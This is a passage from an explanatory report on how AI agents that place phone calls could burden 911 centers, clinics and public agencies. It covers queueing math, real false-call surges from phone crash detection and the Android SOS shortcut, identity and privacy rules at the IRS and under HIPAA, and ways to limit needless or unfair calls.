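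A needless call takes up the center's time, including any spent calling back or sending someone to look. It delays other callers only when every call-taker is busy, but that delay can last minutes, which could be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest.

### Five call-takers and two-minute calls

Planners estimate these delays with Erlang C, a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. Los Angeles police still use a calculator based on it to work out how many 911 operators they need, according to a City of Los Angeles staffing report (2026).

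Suppose a center has five call-takers and an average call lasts two minutes. At 60 calls an hour, callers need 120 minutes of conversation every hour, so on average two call-takers are busy. That average is the load, A. The chance that a new caller finds all five busy is

P = X ÷ (S + X)

where S = 1 + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24, and X = (A⁵/120) × 5/(5 − A).

S represents all the situations in which at least one call-taker is free, and X represents those in which none is. With a load of 2, S is 7 and X is 0.444, so P, the share of callers who have to wait, is 0.444 ÷ 7.444, or about 6%. Most of them won't wait long, because five busy call-takers finish a call every 24 seconds on average. The share of all callers who wait more than 15 seconds is P × e^(−(5 − A) × 15/120). Here the exponential term is 0.687 and the share is 4%, so the center answers 96% of calls within 15 seconds.

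The same steps for busier hours give these results:

| Calls an hour | Load | Callers who wait at all | Answered within 15 seconds | Average wait | Total waiting added by one more call an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 6% | 96% | 2 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 90 | 3 | 24% | 82% | 14 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 120 | 4 | 55% | 51% | 66 seconds | 9 minutes |

The usual industry standard, set by the 911 professional body NENA, is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. The imaginary center meets both targets at 60 calls an hour. It starts to miss the 20-second target at about 66 calls an hour and the 15-second target at about 76, so about six needless calls an hour would put it below the standard. To meet both targets, it would need seven call-takers at 90 calls an hour and eight at 120.

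The last column matters most for AI agents. An extra call takes two minutes of staff time at any hour, but it causes about 40 times as much waiting in the busiest hour as in the quietest. A developer that counts an agent's needless calls without considering when and where they arrive will misjudge the harm.

Small centers are less able to absorb extra calls. Two call-takers who get 24 calls an hour are each as busy as the five who get 60, but they answer only 80% of calls within 15 seconds, because both are on the phone at once much more often than all five are.

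Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady rate, that the center answers them in order and that no caller hangs up. In practice some callers do hang up, which shortens the queue, but the center often has to call them back. Needless calls may also last longer than ordinary ones. Thirty false calls of four minutes each put the same load on the center as 60 two-minute calls, so they would move it from the top row of the table to roughly the bottom row.

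### How much slack American centers have

The United States has about 240 million 911 calls a year, according to an old NENA estimate. The total seems to have fallen since. The County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania, using reports to the FCC, describes a decline between 2021 and 2024 both nationally and in Pennsylvania. The state's 63 centers took 13.9 million calls in 2024, or about 6,600 for each of its 2,100 active 911 employees.

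In a 2025 survey by NENA and Carbyne, most emergency call centers reported that non-emergency calls made up more than half of their volume, according to Conduit Street's *Annual 9‑1‑1 Report Sounds National Alarm* (2025). More than half of the centers also reported frequent system failures or overloads. Carbyne, whose software New Orleans uses, sells tools for handling surplus calls, so it benefits from such findings. The survey's "volume" may well include calls to ten-digit lines that the same staff answer.

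The same survey found that 74% of centers had at least one open position, down from 82% a year earlier (EMS1, 2025). The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (2023) estimated that an average of about 25% of jobs at centers were vacant between 2019 and 2022. In August, Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) still described many centers as short-staffed and busy with non-emergency calls.

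Answer times vary widely between places. Guilford County, North Carolina, answered 99.9% of its 911 calls within 10 seconds in 2025, according to the Rhino Times (2026). King County's *911 Call Statistics*, which covers 11 centers in and around Seattle, puts the share answered within 15 and 20 seconds at around 95% to 98% in each month from October 2025 to September 2026. Los Angeles is much worse off. Its police get an average of 332 emergency calls an hour and would need 100 operators over each 24 hours to meet the 15-second standard, but they had 92 vacancies in October 2025.

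A few dozen needless calls a day would have little effect in Guilford County, but in Los Angeles they would add to a queue that is already too long.

### Crash alerts from skiers

In September 2022, Apple released a feature that detects severe car crashes on the iPhone 14 and its newest watches. The device sounds an alarm and starts a countdown, which lasts 20 seconds on the phone. If the user doesn't cancel, the device calls 911, and an automated voice reports a crash and gives the device's coordinates. That winter, skiing repeatedly triggered the feature. Skiers fall and stop suddenly, and many didn't notice the alarm because they were wearing helmets and several layers of clothing.

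Summit County, Colorado, has four ski areas and, at the time, had a team of two call-takers. Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that the county received 111 automatic crash alerts in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January. It received 71 on one December weekend, and The Colorado Sun (2022) reports that none involved an emergency. Dispatchers in Pitkin County and Vail got 15 to 20 a day, and those in Grand County got 20 to 30. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports that the sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls after December 1.

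Richtel, reporting for the *New York Times*, spent a Sunday morning in the Summit County center. By about noon, the center had taken 30 calls, 11 of them crash alerts. A dispatcher called the phone back after each alert. If nobody answered, a sheriff's sergeant tried calling and texting. The sergeant had seven such cases that morning and asked the ski patrol to go and look in four of them. Dispatchers often had to put other callers on hold to make these callbacks, including people with real emergencies.

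The center's interim director, Trina Dummer, said the alerts were also desensitizing her team. Grand County's sheriff told operators to ignore silent crash alerts from the slopes, reasoning that none so far had been real and that a passer-by would normally call. That saved a lot of time, but a skier who hits a tree out of sight may get no response to a correct alert.

Apple said software updates in late 2022 were meant to reduce the false calls. Summit County's sheriff saw no improvement, and the county's January count was the highest of the three, though January is a busy month for skiing.

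False alerts also happen outside ski areas. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* reports that Waukesha County, Wisconsin, had more than 300 accidental 911 alerts in one weekend in 2023, but doesn't specify how many came from crash detection.

These figures apply only partly to AI agents. An agent could ask a skier whether he is hurt and understand "leave me alone", and it could tell a dispatcher that he was on a chairlift a minute ago. A watch and its recorded message can't do these things, so an agent ought to prevent some needless calls and shorten others. But an agent can also find many more reasons to call, such as an email, a missed appointment or a joke, while Apple's sensor reacts to sudden movement.

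### Lives saved and false calls

Apple told Richtel that crash and fall detection had already helped save several lives. Its examples include a driver in Indianapolis who hit a telephone pole and a hiker in New Jersey who fell down a cliff. In Vail, two iPhones called 911 at the same moment after their owners were in the same real car crash. Pitkin County's dispatchers had helped fallen hikers whose watches raised the alarm. But dispatchers in the Colorado ski counties struggled to remember any skier a watch had saved.

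Nobody has published a national count of rescues and false calls side by side, so the ratio is unknown. As a rough estimate, if a false call takes 20 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, it costs about $13 in wages. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so one rescue would offset the wages spent on about a million false calls.

Delays to other callers do more harm than the extra wages, however. If false calls take a center from 60 to 120 calls an hour, everyone else waits about a minute longer on average, and a person in cardiac arrest loses roughly a tenth of their chance of survival in that time. Even a very poor ratio of rescues to false alarms may therefore be acceptable at a quiet center, but at a saturated one the delays may kill more people than the devices save.

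The ratio also depends on where the device is. A sudden stop followed by silence is good evidence of a crash on a highway but almost none on a ski run. Switching off the car-crash trigger on ski runs would have eliminated most of the false calls in these counties while missing very few rescues. An agent's maker could similarly set different thresholds for a user who has a heart condition and one who is writing a crime novel.

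### Android's emergency shortcut

Android phones caused a larger surge. An update issued between October 2022 and February 2023 let users call emergency services by pressing the power button five times, and many phones had this feature on by default. Phones in pockets and handbags began placing calls without their owners knowing.

*The False Call Mystery* (2023), by EENA, the association for Europe's 112 emergency number, reports that operators in the Netherlands noticed from February that they were getting many more silent calls. When they rang back, most people said the phone had called by itself from a pocket or bag. Nearly all the devices were Android. Countries don't routinely share call statistics, so the Dutch service had to ask EENA whether anyone else had the same problem. Almost every country EENA contacted did.

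In Sweden, 40% to 45% of calls to 112 were silent, or about 10,000 extra false calls a week. False calls rose by 500% in Austria in May, and the Canadian centers in a survey had 56,700 more in May 2023 than in May 2022. According to NENA's *Update on Android Emergency SOS Feature & Accidental 9-1-1 Calls*, centers in the United States reported up to 30% more calls in May and June, mostly because of the Android Emergency SOS shortcut. In June 2023, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office complained in *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* that Anoka County was getting hundreds of accidental calls a day.

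In Britain, the National Police Chiefs' Council named the update that same month as a significant cause of record numbers of 999 calls, according to *Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls* (Jacques, 2023). Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls between midnight and 7 p.m. on June 18 and spent around 20 minutes on each, the Exmouth Journal (2023) reports. At that rate, the calls took about 56 hours of work. In Scotland, 999 calls to the police were up 37% in June, or 23,333 calls, and the growth lasted until November, according to the Scottish Police Authority (2024). The authority blames the update most, but also extreme weather, large public events and new rules on a breed of dog.

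EENA estimated that Sweden's 10,000 weekly calls required more than 80 extra full-time call-takers, assuming 20 minutes per call. That is probably too high, because the 20 minutes came from a British police force that has to investigate abandoned calls, and not every country requires this. Silent calls can still take a long time. Oregon, where accidental calls jumped by 40%, has a similar routine to Britain's. If nobody answers the callback, an officer has to find the caller, according to OPB's *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (2023).

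Requiring users to confirm the call worked. Samsung changed its software so that five presses brought up a prompt instead of placing the call. The update was ready for most of its devices by the end of June 2023, but mobile carriers then took months to send it out. Google later made users touch and hold the screen before its safety app would call. By September, EENA considered the problem largely solved. Police Scotland's 999 calls fell by 11.7% in 2024 but remained 4.6% above their 2022 level, so the phones were not the only cause of the rise.

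Android Central's *Android's Emergency SOS mishap is now a thing of the past* points out that the confirming step could make it harder to get help in a real emergency. The shortcut originated in a 2016 Indian law that required panic buttons on phones, because a woman under attack may have only a second or two before someone takes her phone. A prompt on the screen removes some of that protection.

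For makers of AI agents, the speed of the surge matters as much as its size. One change to a default setting raised the number of emergency calls on several continents within months. An update to an AI model could do the same overnight, because cloud-based agents don't depend on carriers to deliver new software. The maker could also withdraw the update just as quickly, if someone is counting the calls.

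### The forecast that devices would make a third of emergency calls

In 2025, several publications repeated a prediction that by 2026 a third of emergency calls would come from smart devices or AI assistants. Route Fifty gave the figure as 33% without naming a source. In November, Clarke (2025), in *As smart devices change emergency calls, 911 centers must adapt*, credited it to "researchers". Clarke helps run the 911 center in Fairfax County, Virginia, and an executive at Hexagon, which sells software to such centers, contributed to the article. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, attributed the prediction to "experts" in June, citing only Clarke. None of the three identifies the original study, so readers can't check the estimate.

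The available counts make it very unlikely that devices and assistants place a third of American 911 calls. If Americans still make around 240 million calls a year, a third would be 80 million. At the height of the Android fault, the worst-hit American centers reported about 30% more calls than usual. Even if phones placed every extra call by accident, those calls were about 23% of the centers' total, during a global malfunction that the manufacturers then fixed.

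British figures are a partial check. The government's guide to the emergency numbers, *999 and 112*, counts 146,619 eCalls from cars among 37.7 million calls in 2024, or about 0.4%. It doesn't count calls from watches and phones separately, so the total for all devices must be higher, but it would have to be more than 80 times higher to reach a third of all calls.

AI assistants probably add very little so far, because the products that can make phone calls are so new. Automated calls have exceeded a third of all calls in some places for short periods, as they did in Summit County on that January morning. Faults caused those surges, and a center that based its staffing on the forecast would be assuming that such faults will continue permanently.

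### A thousand agents and one crash

Emergency calls already come in bursts. One crash on a busy road can bring dozens of reports, because passing drivers have phones. About 600 people called one center's non-emergency line within two hours about the same power outage, and one of them needed help with a lifesaving medical device, according to a technology supplier's account in the Independent Tribune.

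The Erlang formula doesn't work for such bursts, because the calls are no longer independent. Suppose the power fails in a town and 1,000 agents simultaneously call the center with five call-takers. Clearing the calls would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each, and over an hour even at 20 seconds each. Someone who then called about a heart attack would join the back of the queue.

AI agents could cause worse bursts of calls than people do. Drivers pass a crash at different moments, and many see the flashing lights and decide not to call. Copies of the same agent may get the same news at the same second, reason about it in the same way, and all call at once. They also don't hang up out of boredom, so the queue wouldn't shrink the way it does when people give up.

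Redialing adds to call volume. An agent with the only report of a man in danger should call again immediately if the line drops. But if 1,000 agents reporting an outage all do this, every dropped call returns at once and the center never catches up. Software engineers usually deal with this by making each program wait a random time before it tries again, and longer after each failure. An agent should wait this way when it reports a known incident, but not when it calls about a particular person who needs help.

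A company whose agents all run on its own servers can see when many of them are about to report the same incident, and can stop most of them before they call. This is an advantage over a crowd of drivers, who can't know that 40 others have already called.

### How New Orleans screens duplicate crash calls

New Orleans has had a tool for this problem since the fall of 2023. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's 911 center, explains the tool in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), which it published after a newspaper headline suggested that software would replace its staff.

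The software answers a call only if someone has already reported a crash, responders know about it, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 meters of the crash. It tells the caller they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except yes, in any language, sends the call back into the queue for a human. If the answer is yes, the software says that 911 has a report of the crash, asks anyone who was involved or has more information to stay on the line, and tells the others they may hang up. The center records every call.

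This design handles the worst mistakes sensibly. After the newspaper story, someone asked online what would happen to a caller who pretends to order a pizza because an attacker is listening, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). That caller wouldn't say yes when the machine asked about a car crash, so the call would go to a human after the short delay of the question.

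The tool could miss new emergencies. A circle with a radius of 200 meters covers about 31 acres, which in a city can include hundreds of homes and a second crash. A caller who says yes and hangs up might have seen that second crash, or an injured passenger nobody else has noticed. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) warns that speech recognition may fail with strong accents. The agency says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, and its director, Karl Fasold, credits the center's AI tools with reducing overtime (*Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, federal case studies from NTIA, 2024). But the agency has not published how many callers hang up or how often one of them had something new to report.

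The tool would probably miss many AI agents because it relies on the caller's location, and an agent's internet call may show its user's home address or no location. An agent in a car with an injured driver might also hang up too early, on learning that 911 already knows about the crash. It should confirm that it is calling about that crash, then stay on the line to give the new information about the driver.

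### Keeping the load down

The easiest remedy is for the agent to ask the user before it dials. A prompt like this ended the Android surge. In 2017, after a prank led phones to dial 911, Apple made iPhones ask for confirmation before calling a number in a link, Fortune (2017) reports. Samsung's prompt places no call unless the user agrees, while Apple's crash detection calls unless the user objects. Apple's design therefore calls 911 for a driver who has passed out, but also for an unhurt skier who can't hear the alarm, while Samsung's would place neither call.

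An agent can combine them better than a phone button can. It should normally wait for the user to say yes before placing a delegated call, because the user was awake a moment ago. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should call only if it has independent evidence of danger, such as a description of stroke symptoms, because many silent users have just put their phones down, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

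When many agents detect the same incident, sending one report would do the most good. In the power outage, the maker could place a single call, or better, notify the electricity company, and report roughly how many users have lost power. Each agent would then ask its own user whether anyone is hurt or depends on powered medical equipment. The agent would place a separate emergency call if the user says yes, or if the user doesn't reply and the agent knows they have a ventilator at home. Without these individual checks, merging the reports would hide the one caller in 600 who needed help. Different companies would each send their own report, but five or ten calls are manageable.

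A limit on how many emergency calls an agent can make is easy to build, but the right level is hard to choose. A cap on each user stops one faulty agent from calling 50 times, but it doesn't stop 1,000 agents from calling once each. A company-wide cap would stop those calls, but once it was reached, it would also block the next call about a real heart attack. It makes more sense for the limit to trigger a review. When calls to one center rise far above normal, the company's staff would check them within minutes, hold back reports that repeat a known incident and let the rest through.

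Makers can also release updates gradually. Suppose a company's agents place 1,000 emergency calls a day and a faulty update would raise that to 10,000. If the update goes to 1% of users first, it produces about 90 extra calls a day instead of 9,000, and the company can see that those users' agents are calling ten times as often as they should. These measures don't stop someone who floods emergency lines on purpose, because attackers won't choose a product that restrains them. Telephone companies and the 911 networks have to deal with that threat.

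Centers could put AI callers in a separate queue, but people would still sometimes have to wait for a call-taker to finish talking to an agent. Suppose the center with five call-takers gets 60 calls an hour from people and 60 needless ones from agents. If people always go first, their average wait falls from 66 seconds to 22, and the center answers 62% of their calls within 15 seconds instead of 51%, which is still far below the standard. The agents' average wait rises to almost two minutes, even for those reporting real emergencies. Ruth Hale's agent could wait behind people reporting loud music while she lies on her kitchen floor.

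A separate queue works much better if software answers it instead of people, and some centers already use software on their less urgent lines. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processes up to 40% of calls to the administrative line, according to CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency. In Monterey County, California, an AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, the county's 911 director told NTIA. An agent calling to ask when the fireworks start could get its answer from such a system and take up almost no staff time. Reports of danger to a person should still go to a human in the usual order.

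Charging the maker would put some of the cost on the company that can prevent it, much as many cities already charge for false burglar alarms. At $50 a call, Summit County's 524 alerts in January 2023 would have brought in $26,200, enough to pay for some extra staff but too little to matter much to Apple. A much larger fee would matter to a company, but it might also lead the company to remove emergency calling altogether, including for the driver in Indianapolis. Charging only for needless calls above an allowed rate would reduce that risk, and charging more for calls to overloaded centers would match the fee more closely to the harm. Counties would generally need a new law to collect such a fee.

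Dummer proposed that Apple set up its own call center if it wanted the feature. Apple's staff would call the skier first and pass on only the cases that still looked serious. That would have shifted work to Apple from the sergeant who spent that Sunday calling skiers. This screening would delay the 911 report of a real crash by a minute or two, so it suits triggers that are usually wrong but would be a poor rule for an agent whose user has just described a stroke.

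## Routine calls to hospitals and public agencies

Most people who call a hospital want an appointment, a test result or an explanation of a bill. The federal robocall rule protects the hospital's emergency line from automated calls, but generally not its appointment desk or the main number of a tax or licensing office. Сизов (2026) reports in *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, named the DMV, the state office that issues driver's licenses, among the calls people don't want to make that Muse could take over.

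A needless call to the DMV wastes a clerk's time and makes other people wait, but unlike a needless 911 call, it doesn't risk delaying an ambulance. The moral case against letting AI agents call is therefore weaker than it is for 911, and the user's convenience counts for more. The harder problems are how the clerk can know that the agent is authorized to act for its user, and how agents' calls affect everyone else in the queue.

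### Permission to discuss someone's affairs

An agent can ask a clinic for its opening hours without anyone's permission, but it needs permission when the answer would reveal something about a patient. The federal health-privacy rules under HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) don't prevent Ruth Hale's agent from telling a clinic that she would like an appointment. They do restrict whether the clinic can tell the agent when her next appointment is, because answering would confirm that she is a patient.

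Ruth can let someone else get the answer in two main ways. The clinic may tell a relative, a friend or another person she identifies what they need to know to help with her care or her bills, as long as she agrees or doesn't object. She can also sign an authorization that names who will release the information, who will receive it, what it covers and when it expires. Under HIPAA the recipient has to be a "person", which includes companies but probably not software. She could therefore name Acme, the company that makes her agent.

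The receptionist still has to check that the caller is Acme's software and that Ruth sent it, and HIPAA leaves the method largely up to the clinic. She may also refuse to talk to it, because both kinds of permission allow the clinic to share information but don't require it to. HIPAA usually stops protecting the information once Acme has it, because the rules cover clinics, insurers and their contractors but not most makers of consumer apps. Ruth may not realize this when she signs.

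The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, is much stricter. A tax tip from the IRS (2026) lists four ways for a taxpayer to let someone else deal with the agency, and none of them suits an AI agent:

| Permission | Who can hold it | Obstacle for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | An individual whom the IRS allows to represent taxpayers | Software can't qualify |
| Tax information authorization | A person the taxpayer appoints to receive information | The caller must prove their own identity |
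| Third-party designee | A person the taxpayer names on a tax return | Covers only that return, and the form asks for a person |
| Oral disclosure | A person the taxpayer brings into a call or meeting | Normally ends with the conversation, and software isn't a person |

Anyone who calls under either of the first two must usually give their own Social Security or taxpayer number and date of birth, and an AI agent has neither. An Acme employee could supply theirs, but might as well make the call too. The Social Security Administration similarly recognizes only individuals as representatives in benefit claims.

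The IRS's *Operational Guidelines Overview* (2026), part of its employee manual, tells staff not to begin the identity check if the caller is an AI assistant or a robotic calling service. They must disconnect immediately and take the next call. The IRS expanded this passage in May 2026 and revised it again in June.

A taxpayer who needs help can still bring in another person. If an employee notices that the taxpayer's daughter is telling him the answers, he has to answer the basic identity questions himself. He can then agree aloud to let the employee talk to her. It is less clear what happens if he passes the check and asks the employee to continue with his AI agent, because employees are told to hang up when the caller is an AI assistant, and the caller here is human.

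A taxpayer could reasonably argue that IRS staff should speak with him while an AI agent listens on his phone. The IRS manual lets staff discuss taxes with someone on a cordless or mobile phone without asking how secure it is, because the taxpayer accepted that risk by choosing the device. An agent listening in looks like a similar risk. The IRS could reply that a phone only carries the conversation, while an agent may store it and act on it.

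The IRS has good reason to check callers carefully. Between August 2023 and April 2024, criminals exploited its telephone line for tax professionals and filed 4,828 returns claiming nearly $462 million in refunds. The IRS detected 4,254 of them but still lost an estimated $47 million, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Fraudsters get $47 million from practitioner priority service line scheme*. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that staff had alerted managers to the scheme but the agency did little to stop it (*Actions Were Not Taken to Timely Strengthen Practitioner Priority Service Telephone Line*). With AI agents, a gang could try stolen identities on far more calls than its members could make themselves.

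According to the manual, AI calls can often be recognized by repeated recorded messages, which may begin with a notice that the call is being transcribed. But a criminal's agent won't say it is an AI, and if it speaks fluently while posing as the taxpayer, it won't give those clues either. Staff following the rule will therefore mostly catch clumsy agents and those that disclose they are AI. The rule also gives developers a reason to omit the disclosure that 911 call-takers need.

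A better method could build on the four-digit PIN that IRS employees can already issue when transferring calls. Once an employee has checked a taxpayer's identity, the PIN spares the next employee from repeating the questions. It expires when the call ends, and staff can't accept it from third parties. The IRS could let taxpayers log in to their online accounts and create a similar code for an AI agent, valid for one call and one question, such as the date of a refund. A thief with the taxpayer's password could also create a code, but could already read much of the account online.

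### Calls between clinics and insurers

Clinics already use AI agents to call health insurers, and patient permission is much less of an obstacle for these calls. HIPAA lets a clinic and an insurer exchange the information they need for payment without a new signature from the patient. The clinic can hire a software company to make the calls if the company signs a contract that binds it to the privacy rules. The agent gives the clinic's provider number and the patient's date of birth and insurance number, as a human employee would.

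Many of these calls concern prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient gets it. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, doctors reported an average of 39 such requests per physician each week, which took the physician and staff 13 hours. That time includes forms and websites as well as calls, so a calling agent could save only some of it. Several companies, including Infinitus in San Francisco, sell agents for this work. Most published success rates come from the sellers, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent reports a wrong answer about coverage.

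These calls can be wasteful when the insurer also uses software to answer, because the clinic's AI agent is then listening to another computer read a database aloud. Electronic formats for the same questions have existed for more than 20 years, but many clinics still telephone because the electronic reply lacks a detail they need. A federal rule from January 2024 gave Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer until January 1, 2027 to let clinics' software submit prior authorization requests directly, except for drugs.

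Public agencies can copy the data connection between insurers and clinics more easily than they can build the same trust. An insurer deals with the same clinics every day and can complain to them about a faulty agent. A county benefits office, by contrast, may hear from thousands of users' agents only once each, and it has no contract with any of the companies that make them.

### People who can't wait on hold

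An hourly worker can't spend two hours of a shift on hold with a benefits office. Someone with a severe stammer may dread the call, especially if clerks have hung up on them before. Bell notes that Muse can wait on hold for its user, and Keverenge reports that Gemini handles hold music and phone menus.

An agent that only waits on hold doesn't need permission to discuss anyone's affairs. When a clerk picks up, the agent can connect the user, who answers the identity questions. This would help a user who can step away for ten minutes to take the call. At the IRS, however, the agent would have to connect the user without speaking, because employees are supposed to hang up if a synthetic voice asks them to hold.

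The woman with the stammer needs the agent to talk as well. Loosemore suggests that in Britain she might be able to insist on this, because having Muse call a service for her could be a "reasonable adjustment" under the Equality Act 2010. If the way a service works puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the service has to take reasonable steps to avoid that, and it is supposed to plan for this before anyone complains.

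A benefits office that people can reach only by telephone clearly puts her at a disadvantage. Whether it must accept her agent depends on how well that would work, what it would cost and what else the office offers. If she can use a good text chat with the same staff, the office has probably done enough, because the Act doesn't entitle her to the adjustment she likes best. If she can reach the office only by telephone, her argument is strong. She would still have to show that she had allowed the office to discuss her file with the agent, because data protection law also applies.

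The hourly worker has no such claim, because it depends on having a disability. Loosemore fears that people will misuse the Act to make services accept their agents. Clerks can't easily tell who has a genuine need, and asking every caller for medical proof would be slow and humiliating. An office that accepts agents for disabled callers will therefore probably accept them for everyone eventually. Loosemore thinks services have a few years to prepare before such agents become mainstream, and Muse hasn't officially launched in Britain. American offices had about two months between Meta's first limited test and the launch to all paying subscribers.

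### Paid places in the tax queue

The best precedent for machines that wait on hold is enQ, a Florida company that launched in 2016. Its bots called the IRS and waited on hold on various service lines. When a paying customer called enQ, the company gave them a bot's place near the front of the queue. Plans cost about $100 to $300 a month, and enQ advertised that it cut waits by up to 90%. One accountant told AP that his firm spent more than $5,000 a year on the service and saved hours every day.

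The company had many frustrated callers to sell to. In 2020 the IRS answered only 24% of roughly 100 million calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The IRS can’t handle taxpayers’ calls* (2021). In 2021 it answered 11% of 282 million, AP reports, and at the busiest point it received more than 1,500 calls a second. Many of these calls were probably from people redialing, so the share of taxpayers who never got through must have been smaller than 89%.

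Robert Nassau, who ran a legal clinic for low-income taxpayers at Syracuse University, guessed that enQ's customers were delaying his students by a couple of days. In a November 2021 letter, four senators from both parties asked the IRS to investigate (Cassidy, Menendez and colleagues, 2021, *Senators Say Pay Option May Be Worsening IRS Phone Service*). They objected to a "two-tiered system" for a free public service and suggested that the IRS look at a law against interfering with tax administration. They also found it "curious" that the share of calls answered had dropped so sharply since enQ started. The timing is weak evidence that enQ caused the drop, because the pandemic and a staff shortage hit the IRS in the same period.

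Even without that effect, the service was unfair to other callers. When a customer takes a place that a bot has held, the IRS answers as many calls as before, but somebody who couldn't pay waits longer. If no customer wants the place, the bot has still tied up a line, and an IRS employee may pick up and find nobody there.

Tax Notes (2022) reported that an IRS official announced a pilot program in October 2022 that would use AI to screen out these calls. Within days, a lawyer who called the agency had to repeat "I pay my taxes on time" before she heard the menu, and other callers had to do simple sums, according to Tax Notes. The lawyer's wait was no shorter, but she got into the queue at once, without redialing. EnQ suspended its service on three kinds of line. Today's AI agents would pass both tests easily, so the IRS would need another way to keep them out.

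Unlike enQ's bots, a consumer agent waits for a particular person who has a question, which is closer to asking a friend to hold the phone than to buying a place from a tout. But Muse's calling plan starts at $20 a month, a fifth of enQ's cheapest price, so many more people can afford it. A careless developer could also have the agent join several queues at once and leave all but the fastest.

Service has improved since then, but unevenly. The IRS's official service level is roughly the share of callers seeking an employee who reached one. In 2025 it was 87% on the main account lines, 35% on the line for payment plans and 29% on the line for identity theft, according to CPA Trendlines' *IRS Call Stats Improve Unless You're a Tax Pro* (2025). It was 61% on the line for tax professionals, where the IRS began its screening. Identity theft victims therefore have one of the strongest reasons to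 want an AI agent that waits on hold for them.

Callers who get through don't always get help either. The Tax Adviser's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service* reports that the inspector general's staff listened to 200 recorded calls and concluded that about a quarter of callers to the two lines got poor service in a three-month period of 2025. An AI agent would be no improvement on a confused taxpayer if it accepted a wrong answer.

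### If everyone's agent waited

Suppose a benefits office has ten clerks who can each take 48 calls a day, or 480 in total. On an ordinary day, 800 people call, 200 with urgent problems, such as a stopped payment when rent is due, and 600 with routine questions. The office can't answer them all, so the wait is long and people give up. Most of the urgent callers stay on the line, but 20 hang up because they are ill, at work or out of prepaid minutes.

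Now suppose everyone has an agent. Nobody gives up, and because calling takes the user no effort, the number of routine questions rises to 1,000. All the agents call as soon as the office opens, so it is a matter of chance who gets through. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the agents checked the office's website first and settled 720 of the routine questions there. All the numbers are invented.

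| Who waits | Calls | Urgent calls answered | Routine calls answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 180 of 200 | 300 of 600 |
| Agents | 1,200 | 80 of 200 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Agents that check the website first | 480 | 200 of 200 | 280 of 280 |

In the second row, the office does the same amount of work but helps fewer than half as many people with urgent problems. The 20 people who used to give up benefit, since about eight of them now get through on the first day. The 720 agents that failed to get through call again the next morning along with 1,200 new ones, which lowers the chance of an answer from 40% to 25%.

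Waiting on hold is a bad way to limit calls because it wastes hours of people's lives and is hardest on those who are sick or poor, but it does discourage trivial ones. If AI agents do the waiting, hospitals and agencies have to find a fairer way to choose whom to help first.

The obvious first step is to offer callbacks, which let callers leave a number and be called back in turn, so they don't need an AI agent to wait on hold. The IRS already does this on some lines. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the agency, warned Congress in 2022 that callbacks would not help with the 250 million calls the IRS hadn't answered if it had staff to answer only 32 million. Her objection applies equally to AI agents, which can wait on hold but don't add staff to answer calls.

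The office could also give each person one place in the queue, however many times their agent calls, and put urgent cases first. Agents would then have a reason to exaggerate how urgent their cases are, but a clerk can often check the claim. A stopped payment, for example, shows up in the file. The biggest gain in the table comes from the agents' behavior, so a maker that wants public offices to accept its product should have the agent look for the answer online before joining a queue.

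### Hanging up on an agent

Сизов reports that many businesses hang up when they realize the caller is an AI. A restaurant that hangs up loses a booking, and the customer can eat somewhere else. A taxpayer can't switch to another tax agency, so a public agency needs a better reason to refuse her AI agent, and it should leave her another way to get help.

No American law appears to give people a general right to have software speak for them to a public office. An agency that refuses such calls can argue that it can't verify the agent or that it would be disclosing private records to an unknown company. Disability law is the main limit on these refusals. State and local agencies and hospitals must answer calls made through a telecommunications relay service just as they answer other calls. In such a service, an operator or approved system passes on the words of a deaf or speech-impaired caller.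 A consumer agent that chooses its own questions doesn't qualify as a relay service. But if a disabled person can't use the telephone without such an agent, the office has to offer something that works about as well.

Instead of calling the IRS, taxpayers can visit an office, check their account online or text-chat with an employee, who can act on the account once the taxpayer has logged in. These options probably work quite well for a deaf taxpayer with a computer, but they are less useful to someone who is housebound, has no internet connection and struggles to speak.

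The instruction to hang up at once could cut off people who aren't using an agent. Someone who types through a speech program has a synthetic voice, and someone who relies on live captions may well open with a notice that the call is being transcribed. The IRS manual lists such a notice as a sign of an AI caller. Before hanging up, the employee should ask whether a person is on the line and allow time for an answer.

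An abrupt hang-up can also lengthen the queue, because the agent can't tell a refusal from a dropped connection and may dial again. The employee could instead say, "We can't talk to AI assistants. Please call us yourself or use our online chat." That takes about six seconds and gives a well-made agent a reason to stop calling.

Hospitals need to be more careful than tax offices about hanging up on AI agents, because an agent may be calling about a symptom such as chest pain. A receptionist should at least ask whether the matter is urgent and, if it is, tell the agent to have the patient call 911. For routine calls, a clinic could sensibly let agents book, move and cancel appointments, which reveals little, but insist on hearing from the patient before it discusses test results. Hospitals seem to have published few rules on patients' agents so far, so the decision often falls to whoever answers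 the phone.

### When software answers too

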